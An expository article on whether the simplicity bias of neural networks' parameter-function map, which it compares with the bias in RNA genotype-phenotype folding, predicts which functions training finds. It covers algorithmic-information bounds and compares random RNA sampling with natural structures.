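# Does the simplicity bias of neural networks, like that of RNA folding, predict what training finds when nothing selects for it?

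## Two maps from many settings to few outcomes

Some systems turn a very large number of possible settings into a smaller number of outcomes. Such a system has a simplicity bias if the outcomes that the most settings produce tend to be simple, meaning that a short description is enough to specify them. RNA, a chain molecule that folds up on itself, is a well-studied case, with enormous numbers of different chains folding into the same few shapes. Similarly, the behaviour of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, and very many different lists produce the same behaviour.

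A biologist can learn a good deal about which RNA shapes occur in living things by picking chains at random and folding them on a computer. It is less obvious that the same method works for neural networks, because engineers normally train a network, adjusting its weights step by step to reduce its errors on a set of examples, rather than picking the weights at random. Many different behaviours usually fit those examples equally well, and the question is whether picking weights at random predicts which one training finds.

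### From RNA sequence to folded shape

An RNA molecule is a chain of bases of four kinds, called A, U, G and C. A can bond with U, G with C and, less commonly, G with U, so the chain can bend back on itself and bases far apart along its length can pair up. The pattern of which bases pair with which is the molecule's secondary structure. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, describe folding in two stages. The bases pair first, and then distant parts of the paired structure come together in three dimensions. The three-dimensional form determines what the molecule does in a cell, but researchers mostly work with the secondary structure because it is much easier to compute and they can approximate many of the molecule's properties from it.

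Take a chain of twelve bases, with its secondary structure written underneath:

```
GGGGAAAACCCC
((((....))))
```

This is a hairpin. The four Gs at one end pair with the four Cs at the other, and the four As between them form a loop. The lower line shows this in what ViennaRNA's *RNA Structures* calls dot-bracket notation. A dot stands for an unpaired base, and a matching pair of brackets stands for two bases that pair with each other. Brackets match from the inside out, as in arithmetic, so the fourth base pairs with the ninth and the first with the twelfth.

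A folding program finds the shape by comparing the free energies of the pairing patterns the chain could form. Patterns with lower energy are more stable. Runs of stacked pairs lower the energy, and loops raise it. The program adds up these contributions and returns the pattern with the lowest total. *Vienna*, Yesselman's guide to a Python version of the ViennaRNA tools, gives an energy of −5.40 kilocalories per mole for the hairpin above.

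All four pairs can still form if one of the As in the loop changes to a G, or if the G and the C of one pair trade places. Changes like these often leave the lowest-energy shape the same, which is why many sequences share one shape. Evolutionary biologists call the sequence the genotype, the shape the phenotype, and the rule that leads from one to the other the genotype-phenotype map. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) applies the term at any biological scale, up to the genes that lay out a body plan.

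All the sequences that fold into one shape make up that shape's neutral set, a term that Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, use for all genotypes with a given phenotype. A neutral set may consist of several separate parts, with no way to get from one to another by single mutations that keep the shape. Srivastava and colleagues call each part a neutral component. This separation matters for a population that moves one mutation at a time, but not for drawing sequences at random.

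A computer can fold every possible sequence of a short RNA chain. There are 4<sup>12</sup>, or about 16.8 million, sequences of length twelve, and *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* counts only 57 folded shapes among them. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports that 87% of these sequences do not fold at all, which leaves about 2.2 million for the 57 shapes. At length twenty there are 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> sequences and 11,219 shapes, according to Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports that 95% of the length-twenty sequences belong to 10% of the shapes. This unevenness is called map bias, whether or not the favoured shapes are simple.

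Schaper and Louis measure the share of a shape *p* by its frequency,

$$F_p = \frac{N_p}{N_G},$$

where $N_p$ is the number of sequences in the neutral set of *p* and $N_G$ is the number of all sequences. $F_p$ is also the probability that a sequence picked uniformly at random folds into *p*, so random picking is a way to measure neutral sets that are too large to count.

### From weights to function

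A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image of a digit, and puts out numbers, such as a score for "this digit is odd". Layers of simple units turn the inputs into the outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The weights and offsets (from here on "weights" covers both) determine which function from inputs to outputs the network computes.

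Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave this rule its name. If $\Theta$ is the set of possible weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions the network can compute, the parameter-function map is

$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta .$$

Louis, an Oxford physicist, also worked with Schaper on RNA, and the 2018 paper deliberately links the two subjects. It takes a bound that relates an outcome's probability to its simplicity, notes that the bound describes RNA folding well, and applies it to neural networks.

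The map from weight settings to functions is many-to-one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, gives the example of swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. This changes the weight setting but not the function, because the next layer adds up the units' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 40 units has 40!, or about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup>, such orderings. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a second symmetry, for ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, also leaves the function unchanged. These symmetries apply to nearly every weight setting alike, so they explain why the map is redundant but not why some functions take up far more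 of weight space than others.

Researchers count two networks as computing the same function if they give the same outputs on a fixed, finite list of inputs. If the networks had to agree on every conceivable image, every function would have probability zero, because images can vary continuously and two randomly drawn networks would practically never agree on all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output, also 0 or 1. The seven inputs can be set in 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 ways, so a function is a string of 128 bits, one output for each setting, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> such strings.

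In that toy case the list covers every possible input, but with images it can't. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits on 10,000 images and looked at their answers on 100 others. They kept only networks that classified all 10,000 training images correctly, so the functions could differ only in the other 100 answers. That still allows 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, functions. Two networks that give the same 100 answers count as one function, even if they would disagree about other images. Every probability below therefore depends on the chosen list of inputs, and a longer list would split each function into several less probable ones.

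Training needs a training set *S*, which pairs inputs with the correct outputs, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent works out the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, 32 of them in the standard set-up of Mingard and colleagues. Training starts from random weights. In most of their experiments it stopped after the first full pass through the data at which the network made no mistakes on the training set.

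With both systems described, the proposed correspondence between them looks like this:

| RNA | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Sequence (genotype) | Setting of the weights |
| Folded shape (phenotype) | Function, as a list of outputs on chosen inputs |
| Genotype-phenotype map | Parameter-function map |
| Neutral set of a shape | All weight settings that compute one function |
| Mutation | Update of the weights |
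| Fitness (higher is better) | Training loss (lower is better) |

### Three probabilities for the same function

The network counterpart of $F_p$ is the prior $P(f)$, the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function *f*. Weights vary continuously, so an integral takes the place of a count. The definition that Mingard and colleagues use comes to

$$P(f) = \int_{\{\theta\,:\,f_\theta = f\}} p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

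Here $p$ is the distribution from which the weights are drawn, typically a bell curve for each weight, and the integral runs only over the weight settings at which the network computes *f*. It gives the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes *f*, which doesn't depend on any training data.

Now bring in a training set *S*. Draw weights at random as before, but throw away every setting that gets even one training example wrong. The probability of *f* among the settings that remain is the random-sampling posterior $P_B(f|S)$, where the B stands for Bayesian. Bayes' rule gives it as

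$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

The likelihood $P(S|f)$ is of the 0-1 kind: it equals 1 if *f* gives the correct output on every example in *S*, and 0 otherwise. The denominator $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. So for any function that fits the data the formula shrinks to

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

and for any two of them, $f_1$ and $f_2$,

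$$\frac{P_B(f_1|S)}{P_B(f_2|S)} = \frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)} .$$

$P(S)$ is the same for both and cancels. Suppose that only three functions fit some training set, with priors of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. Then $P(S)$ is 0.01, and their posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Conditioning on the data rules out every other function and multiplies these three priors by 100, so their ratios stay the same. Among functions that fit, all the variation in $P_B$ therefore comes from the prior. This depends on the all-or-nothing likelihood. If the likelihood gave partial credit for near misses, differences in fit would also affect $P_B$.

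The third quantity describes what training does. The training probability $P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)$ is the probability that an optimiser, started from random weights and trained to fit *S*, ends at *f*:

$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S) = \int p_0(\theta_0)\; q_S(\theta_0 \to f)\; d\theta_0 .$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of the starting weights $\theta_0$, which is usually similar to $p$, and $q_S(\theta_0 \to f)$ is the probability that the optimiser, started from $\theta_0$ and trained on *S*, stops at weights that compute *f*. The integral averages this probability over all possible starting weights. For stochastic gradient descent, the result is written $P_{\text{SGD}}$. To estimate it, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a new random start, and counted how often each function appeared.

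$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)$ measures, in effect, the size of the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which the optimiser reaches it. $P_B(f|S)$ measures the size of the region of weights where the network already computes *f*. Functions with larger regions may well tend to have larger basins, but a function with a small region can still have a larger basin than one with a large region. $P_{\text{OPT}}$ also depends on choices that don't affect $P_B$, such as the learning rate, the batch size and when training stops. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two agree.

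### Two meanings of "without selection pressure"

Selection pressure in evolution means differences in fitness, while in training it means differences in loss, or in reward for reinforcement learning, between the functions a network might compute. "Without selection pressure" can describe two quite different situations.

(a) Several functions fit the training data equally well, so the loss does not distinguish between them. For example, all 10<sup>30</sup> ways to label those 100 held-out images are compatible with making no mistakes on the 10,000 training images. Functions that make the same number of mistakes can still differ somewhat in loss, because a common loss such as cross-entropy keeps falling as a network's scores move further towards the correct side, even once the network classifies every training image correctly.

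(b) A better function exists and selection would favour it, but the search never reaches it. Schaper and Louis simulated this for RNA, in populations that could evolve towards either of two fitter shapes. Mutation produced one shape about 45 times as readily as the other, and the common shape could take over the population even when the rare one was fitter.

Evidence about one situation does not by itself apply to the other. If a search misses a rare but better outcome, we learn little about how often it would end at each of several equally good ones. The central question here concerns (a), whether $P_B(f|S)$ predicts $P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)$ among functions that fit the training data equally well. Mingard and colleagues found that it largely does for the small classifiers they tested, though how far that result generalizes is debatable.

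The RNA work bears on both situations, which are hard to distinguish in natural molecules. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* describes a line of research that ignores fitness differences and compares the shapes found in nature with those of randomly drawn sequences. The two sets look very similar. But natural RNA has functions in the cell, so a close match might mean that many shapes function about equally well (a), or that better shapes exist but are too rare for evolution to have found them (b). Srivastava and colleagues take the match as a hint of (a), since small differences in structure may matter little for function. With networks, an experimenter can at least check that every candidate fits the training set.

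## Why random settings tend to give simple outcomes: the theory

RNA folding and neural networks both tend to produce simple outcomes, even though nothing in the rules for folding RNA or evaluating a network refers to simplicity. The usual explanation comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

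### Programs typed at random

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random. If the typewriter has *M* keys, any particular text of 1,000 characters comes out with probability 1/*M*<sup>1000</sup>. But suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program. The 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;` make it print 010101… to 1,000 digits, so that string now has a probability of about 1/*M*<sup>21</sup>. With 50 keys, this is 1 in 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> instead of 1 in 10<sup>1699</sup>. A string without any pattern does not become more likely, because a program for it has to spell out every digit.

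The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. The program runs on a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer. Switching to a different universal machine changes *K*(*x*) by at most a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this by showing that a universal machine can run another machine's programs if a label identifying that machine is put in front of them. The label's length does not depend on *x*, so it hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter for short ones.

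Most strings are complex. There are fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of length *n* can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Now choose each bit of the program by flipping a coin. In the standard set-up no valid program is the beginning of another, and a given program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The shortest program for *x* therefore already gives *x* a probability of at least 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup>. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all the longer programs for *x* together raise this by no more than a constant factor. This is the coding theorem:

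$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)},$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a number that does not depend on *x*. Leaving that number aside, a string with complexity 20 is 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, times as likely as one with complexity 50.

### A bound for ordinary maps

The coding theorem does not apply directly to RNA folding or neural networks, because neither is a universal machine. *K*(*x*) is also uncomputable, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that avoids both problems. They start with a map *f* that assigns an outcome to each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs of length *n*, and let *P*(*x*) be the share of inputs that lead to outcome *x*.

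1. Given *f* and *n*, a short program can run through all the inputs and list every outcome *x* with its share *P*(*x*). The length of this program does not depend on *x*.
2. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, turns the list into a code in which *x* has a codeword of about 1 − log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*x*) bits. Common outcomes get short codewords. An outcome that one input in 1,024 produces gets 11 bits.
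3. The listing program and the codeword together pick out *x*, so they are a description of it. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, which means that $K(x|f,n) \le -\log_2 P(x) + O(1)$. Here $K(x|f,n)$ is the complexity of *x* for someone who already has *f* and *n*. Rearranging gives

$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x|f,n)+O(1)}.$$

4. Someone who does not have *f* and *n* needs at most $K(f)+K(n)$ extra bits, up to a constant. If these are few compared with *K*(*x*), then $K(x|f,n)$ is close to *K*(*x*), and the details of the map drop out.
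5. Replace *K*(*x*) with a computable stand-in $\tilde K(x)$, such as the length of *x* after compression, and let two constants *a* and *b* absorb the error:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}.$$

Step 3 is the core of the argument. If a large share of the inputs lead to an outcome, we can use that fact to describe the outcome briefly, so a very probable outcome cannot be complex. Step 5 is an approximation, justified by its success on many maps rather than by a proof. The derivation also draws inputs uniformly, whereas a network's weights usually come from a bell curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect other distributions to work too, as long as they have a simple description.

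For $\tilde K$, Dingle and colleagues mostly used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts distinct patterns as it reads through a string. They averaged the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplied by the logarithm of the string's length. To measure an RNA shape, they first converted it to bits, with 00 for a dot, 10 for an opening bracket and 01 for a closing bracket, so the hairpin `((((....))))` becomes 10101010 00000000 01010101. The function of the seven-input network is already a string of 128 bits.

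### Conditions on the map

Dingle and colleagues list five conditions:

1. The map has a short description compared with a typical outcome.
2. There are many more inputs than outcomes. Otherwise the probabilities have little room to differ.
3. There are many outcomes. In very small systems the unknown constants can hide the effect, and RNA chains of around ten bases show it much less clearly than longer ones.
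4. The map is nonlinear, because a linear map cannot favour any outcome.
5. The map does not produce a large fraction of pseudorandom outcomes, which have short descriptions but look random to a compression program.

RNA folding meets the first condition because the pairing rules stay the same however long the chain is. It easily meets the next two, since at length 55 there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup> sequences and 10<sup>13</sup> shapes. For networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that a short procedure (read the weights, fill in the network, evaluate it on every input) describes the whole map. This procedure's description grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs to the network, whereas the list of outputs that defines a typical function doubles in length with each extra yes-or-no input. They consider the fifth condition the least understood, and their evidence for it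 is that they found no function with both high probability and high Lempel–Ziv complexity.

A counterexample from the 2018 paper shows why the first condition matters. The map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix filled at random with +1s and −1s, then writes 0 for each negative result and 1 for the rest. It is heavily biased, and fewer than 0.1% of the outcomes account for more than half of the inputs. But the favoured outcomes are no simpler than the others, because they reflect the 1,024 arbitrary entries of the matrix. When Dingle and colleagues instead built matrices by repeatedly shifting a single row, simplicity bias appeared, but only if that row was very simple. The calculation looks like a layer of a neural network, but the matrix here is a fixed part of the map. In the parameter-function map the weights vary, so their randomness does not make the map complex.

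A map can meet the conditions without being biased, since the bound would still hold if every outcome had the same probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues say the argument shows what form bias takes if there is any. As a rule of thumb for how much bias is needed, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, suggest that the ratio of the largest probability to the smallest should exceed the number of outcomes. They add that nobody fully understands which maps qualify.

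Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* gives a more direct theory for one idealised kind of network, a layered machine in which every node computes a yes-or-no function of all the nodes below it. The distribution of outputs becomes exponentially biased towards simple ones as the number of layers grows. This gives a reason to expect bias in the first place, which the bound does not.

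### Estimating the two constants

The constant *a* sets how steeply the upper limit falls as complexity rises. Dingle and colleagues expect the limit to drop to about 1/*N*<sub>O</sub> for the most complex outcome, where *N*<sub>O</sub> is the number of outcomes. With *b* = 0 as the default, this gives

$$a \approx \frac{\log_2 N_O}{\max \tilde K(x)}.$$

For RNA of length 55, *N*<sub>O</sub> is about 10<sup>13</sup>, or 2<sup>43</sup>. The largest complexity was estimated as the highest value among 250 random strings made from the three bit pairs that stand for dots and brackets. This gave *a* = 0.32, so each ten-unit increase in complexity lowers the limit by a factor of about nine. The value of *b* was set to 3.2 using a modest sample of folded sequences, although the default of zero also gave a reasonable limit.

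The estimate of *a* also worked well for a model of the daily rhythm of cells (0.31), a financial trading model (0.60) and a set of rules for drawing plants (0.13). It failed for a simple version of the matrix map, possibly because a large fraction of inputs gave all zeros. For that map, *a* had to be fitted to the data.

### Simple outcomes that are rare

The coding theorem has a lower limit as well as an upper one, but the bound for ordinary maps has only the upper one. A universal machine can run every short program, so every simple string gets a fair share of the probability. A less powerful map may be unable to produce some simple outcomes easily, or at all. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compare two RNA shapes of length 15:

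```
((.(.(...).).))
.((.((...)).)).
```

Both structures are symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, 21.4, but the lower one is about 560 times as probable. The upper one has two base pairs that don't stack on a neighbour, and few sequences can hold such pairs together.

Rare simple outcomes of this kind turn up in nearly every map that researchers have examined, but random draws seldom produce them, because only unusually simple inputs lead to them and few inputs are simple. The 2020 paper shows that all the outcomes at least Δ bits below the upper limit have a combined probability of at most 2<sup>−Δ+1</sup>, up to a constant factor. For outcomes at least 1,000 times rarer than the limit allows, Δ is about ten, so their combined probability is at most about 1 in 500, up to the same factor. The limit is therefore close to the actual probability of the outcome for most inputs, even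 though it may be far off for most outcomes.

Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how well complexity predicts which of two outcomes is more probable. They always guessed the simpler one and tossed a coin for ties. The guess was right 78% of the time for RNA shapes that came from random sequences, and 71% of the time for shapes picked with equal probability from the list they had found. They expect the second figure would be somewhat lower for all shapes, because the list left out many rare ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Complexity clearly carries information about probability, but it can't replace measuring *P*(*x*).

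The choice of complexity measure matters too. A short program can generate the digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but a compression program can't shorten them, so their measured complexity is high. If a map produced such strings often, they would lie far above the supposed upper limit. For networks, the bit string for a function also depends on the order of the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used plain numerical order, which they argue has a negligible effect, and they also found that probability falls with complexity under several other measures.

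### One simple outcome against many complex ones

Even if each simple outcome is far more probable than each complex one, a random draw need not be simple, because there may be many more complex outcomes. Dingle and colleagues give this warning themselves. Suppose that there are about 2<sup>*K*</sup> outcomes of complexity *K*, and that each has the highest probability the bound allows, 2<sup>−*aK*−*b*</sup>. Their total probability is then

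$$2^{K} \times 2^{-aK-b} = 2^{(1-a)K-b}.$$

If *a* is below 1, the total grows with *K*. The table compares the roughly 1,000 outcomes of complexity 10 with the roughly 10<sup>15</sup> outcomes of complexity 50.

| *a* | One outcome with *K* = 10, compared with one with *K* = 50 | All outcomes with *K* = 10, compared with all with *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 billion times as likely | 1/256 as likely |
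| 1.0 | 1 trillion times as likely | equally likely |
| 1.2 | 280 trillion times as likely | 256 times as likely |

Whether a typical draw is simple therefore depends on both *a* and how fast the number of outcomes grows with *K*. For RNA, the number of shapes grows much more slowly than 2<sup>*K*</sup> on the compression scale. *K* runs up to about 135, but there are only about 2<sup>43</sup> shapes, so an *a* of 0.32 does not mean that complex shapes dominate.

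*Leveraged Learning* (2026) considers all 65,536 functions with four yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It measures a function's complexity by the number of logic gates it needs, and assigns probabilities that fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each additional gate. Each of the ten functions that need no gates is therefore about 20 times as probable as any function that needs three. But 940 functions need three gates, and together they have 19% of the probability, compared with 4% for the ten simplest.

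Either trend can dominate in real networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the two trends nearly cancelled in one network, while drawing the weights from a much wider distribution gave mostly complex functions. Conditioning on training data preserves the relative probabilities of the functions that fit, so under $P_B(f|S)$ a simple function that fits can be much more probable than a complex one that fits. Whether the typical function is simple still depends on how many of each kind fit.

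### Symmetry as a kind of simplicity

A symmetric shape consists of repeated parts, so its description needs only one part and a rule for copying it. Johnston and colleagues therefore treat a preference for symmetry as a special case of the preference for short descriptions. They tested the idea on polyominoes, flat shapes made of square tiles that stick together along matching edges. The genotype specifies the edges, and the complexity of a shape is the smallest number of different edge types that can assemble it. A shape with four identical quarters can reuse the same edges in each quarter, so it needs fewer types, and the rest of the genotype is free to vary.

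In Johnston and colleagues' simulated evolution, every shape made of 16 tiles had the same, maximal fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 (just over one in a million) look the same after a quarter turn, but these 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that the evolving populations settled on. Selection favored shapes with 16 tiles but did not distinguish between them, so it can't explain why so many were symmetric. How often each shape evolved closely followed how often randomly drawn genotypes produced it.

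In RNA secondary structure, the counterpart of this geometric symmetry is the more general property of having a repetitive, compressible pattern. Symmetry also does not guarantee a high probability, as the pair of RNA shapes above shows.

### The same bound for different searches

The bound covers both RNA and networks because its derivation uses only a map with a short description and the share of inputs that lead to each outcome. It does not involve mutation, populations, gradients or a loss. If a training method were designed to find the most complex function that fits the data, the bound and the share of weight settings belonging to each function would stay the same, but the method would almost never find a simple function.

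RNA evolves through mutations that arise without regard to the shape they will produce, whereas gradient descent computes each step from the loss. Johnston and colleagues draw a parallel between the two searches based on experiments in which trained networks reached functions about as often as random sampling did, a result that does not follow from the bound alone.

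## RNA: random sequences compared with natural molecules and simulated evolution

The share of all RNA sequences that fold into each shape predicts quite well which shapes natural RNA molecules have, even though evolution doesn't draw sequences at random. A population inherits its sequences, mutation changes a few bases at a time, and selection removes the molecules that work badly. Simulated evolution suggests that the prediction works because mutation produces common shapes far more often than rare ones, which gives selection many more chances to favor them.

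### Sampling sequences or sampling shapes

*The structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) compares natural RNA with two kinds of random sample. In G-sampling (G for genotype), every sequence is equally likely to be drawn, and a program folds the sampled sequences. In P-sampling (P for phenotype), every possible shape is equally likely to be drawn, however few sequences fold into it. The two methods would give the same results if all neutral sets (the sets of sequences that fold into the same shape) were equally large.

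At length 20, the sizes of neutral sets span more than ten orders of magnitude. Dingle and colleagues took 7,327 fruit-fly sequences of this length from fRNAdb, a database of non-coding RNA, meaning RNA that does a job in the cell itself instead of carrying instructions for a protein. They folded each sequence and estimated how many others share its shape. The distribution of neutral set sizes for these natural sequences was close to the one from G-sampling and far from the one from P-sampling.

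They could not fold every sequence of the longer chains, so they folded random ones, from 300,000 at length 40 down to 1,000 at length 126. They estimated the sizes of the neutral sets with Jörg, Martin and Wagner's method. At length 126, about 10<sup>51.5</sup> sequences share the shape of a typical random sequence, but only about 10<sup>38.6</sup> share a typical shape from P-sampling. The natural molecules again resembled the random sequences. At length 55, about 75% of all sequences fold into 0.1% of the possible shapes, and about 75% of the natural structures were among those shapes.

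Common shapes also tend to have fewer stacks than rare ones. A stack is an unbroken run of base pairs, so the hairpin `((((....))))` has one. For a chain of length *L*, the average number of stacks is about 0.074*L* − 0.38 under G-sampling and 0.177*L* − 0.44 under P-sampling, or about 7 and 17 stacks at length 100. Dingle and colleagues compared these averages with 214 experimentally determined natural structures. Most had stack counts within one standard deviation of the G-sampling average. Natural molecules also matched G-sampling in their robustness, the fraction of single mutations that leave the shape unchanged.

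### How often each shape occurs in nature

These comparisons cover properties of shapes, such as the number of stacks, but not how often each shape occurs. The frequencies of exact structures are hard to estimate because few appear more than once in the database. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar, Šulc and Louis therefore grouped similar structures using RNAshapes, a program with five levels of detail. Level 5, the coarsest, records only the branching pattern. Any single hairpin becomes `[]`, whatever the length of its stem and loop, and a stem that branches into three hairpins becomes `[[][][]]`. Level 3 also records interruptions within a stem.

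They collected all the natural non-coding sequences of six lengths from a larger database, RNAcentral, and removed exact duplicates. They folded these and a set of random sequences with the same program, using five million random sequences at lengths 40 and 55 and one million at each of the other lengths. The table uses level 3 for the two shortest lengths and level 5 for the rest. The last column gives the correlation between the log frequency of a shape in nature and its log frequency among random sequences.

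| Length | Natural sequences | Shapes among them | Number of these that random sampling found | Possible shapes (estimate) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,160 | 18 | 18 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.92 |
| 55 | 8,619 | 63 | 63 | 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.93 |
| 70 | 78,075 | 16 | 16 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.94 |
| 85 | 76,143 | 25 | 24 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 0.86 |
| 100 | 20,314 | 35 | 35 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.95 |
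| 126 | 14,318 | 68 | 68 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.92 |

Random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes. Between a thousand and a million random sequences, fewer than in the full samples, were enough to find essentially all the natural shapes of a given length, although there are about 7 × 10<sup>75</sup> possible sequences at length 126.

At length 55, the random sequences produced 183 shapes, but only 63 of these occur in the database. The correlations therefore describe how common the natural shapes are relative to one another, but not which of the shapes produced by random sequences are absent from nature.

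### Could the match be an artefact?

The natural and random frequencies both depend on the same folding program. If it wrongly favoured certain shapes, the two might agree for that reason alone. Dingle and colleagues cite a test in which a similar program correctly predicted about 73% of the base pairs in known structures, and such programs usually can't predict pseudoknots, in which pairs cross instead of nesting like brackets. The later study therefore repeated the comparison with Rfam, a database that derives structures by aligning related sequences instead of folding each one, and found similar results. The 214 experimental structures are further evidence that the program isn't responsible for the agreement, although they only test the number of stacks.

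A folding program also normally assigns one shape to each sequence. García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023), in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*, point out that a real RNA molecule can adopt several folds, so they give each fold a probability instead. Dingle, Ghaddar and their co-authors found that the comparison with RNAcentral still held when they included folds with slightly higher energy that a molecule could reach through heat alone.

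Grouping shapes makes a match easier to find, because a coarse description leaves fewer ways for two samples to differ. At length 55, about 10<sup>4</sup> random sequences covered the natural shapes at level 5, but covering them at level 1, the finest, took about 10<sup>7</sup>. Comparing the frequencies gave essentially the same result at all five levels. Still, the result concerns broad shapes, and nobody has shown that random sampling predicts how often each exact pattern of base pairs occurs.

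The database may also reflect what biologists like to study. At length 70, the shape `[[][][]]` is clearly more common in RNAcentral than among random sequences. This shape includes the clover leaf of transfer RNA, which helps cells build proteins and has attracted unusual scientific attention. Dingle, Ghaddar and their co-authors argue that if such distortions were generally strong, the frequencies would not agree so closely across lengths and databases.

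Even after exact duplicates are removed, a shape can be common in the database without having evolved many times. Many species inherit the same molecule from a common ancestor, with a few bases changed in each, and their counts treat every version as a separate sequence. Experiments on neural networks can avoid this problem by starting every training run from new random weights.

### Longer molecules and the traces of selection

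The match weakens for longer chains. Ghaddar and Dingle (2023), in *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns*, folded 30,000 random sequences at each of four lengths and compared their level 5 shapes with natural ones. The random sequences included 34 of the 35 natural shapes at length 100, but only 4,111 of 8,738 at length 400. The correlation between random and natural shape frequencies fell from 0.94 at length 100 to 0.89 at 200, 0.79 at 300 and 0.44 at 400.

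Ghaddar and Dingle attribute the low figure at length 400 to noise. The number of possible shapes grows from about 10<sup>9</sup> at length 100 to 10<sup>45</sup> at length 400, so many shapes in a sample of 30,000 appear only once or twice, too few times to estimate their frequencies. This explanation is plausible, but the same data would also fit a real weakening of the match.

For chains of up to 3,000 bases, Ghaddar and Dingle instead counted structural features. Natural and random molecules had similar numbers of helices, junctions and bonds, but differed more in bulges and loops. Both were far from the P-sampling estimates, which were available only for helices and bonds. They also trained a program on these counts, and it could tell natural from random RNA fairly well because the small differences add up. Given one molecule of each kind at length 1,000, it would rate the natural one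 as more likely to be natural about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bulges, loops and bonds were the most useful features.

The differences persisted when Ghaddar and Dingle shuffled the bases within each natural sequence and used the shuffled sequences as the random sample. Shuffling keeps the proportions of the four bases the same, so their unequal frequencies in natural RNA cannot alone explain the differences, and the order of the bases must matter as well. The 2015 study had already found slightly more bonds in natural molecules than in random ones, and suggested that selection for stability against heat was the cause. Random sampling can therefore serve as a baseline, and departures from it may be signs of selection.

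### What the match implies about selection

Secondary structure helps determine the three-dimensional form on which a molecule's function depends, so Dingle and colleagues consider it unlikely that the match arises because secondary structure hardly affects function. That explanation would make the match trivial, since natural sequences would then be random with respect to folding and would reproduce the random frequencies. They also looked separately at 213 natural structures of length 55 and 172 of length 126 where secondary structure is important for function, and the neutral set sizes of these structures still followed G-sampling.

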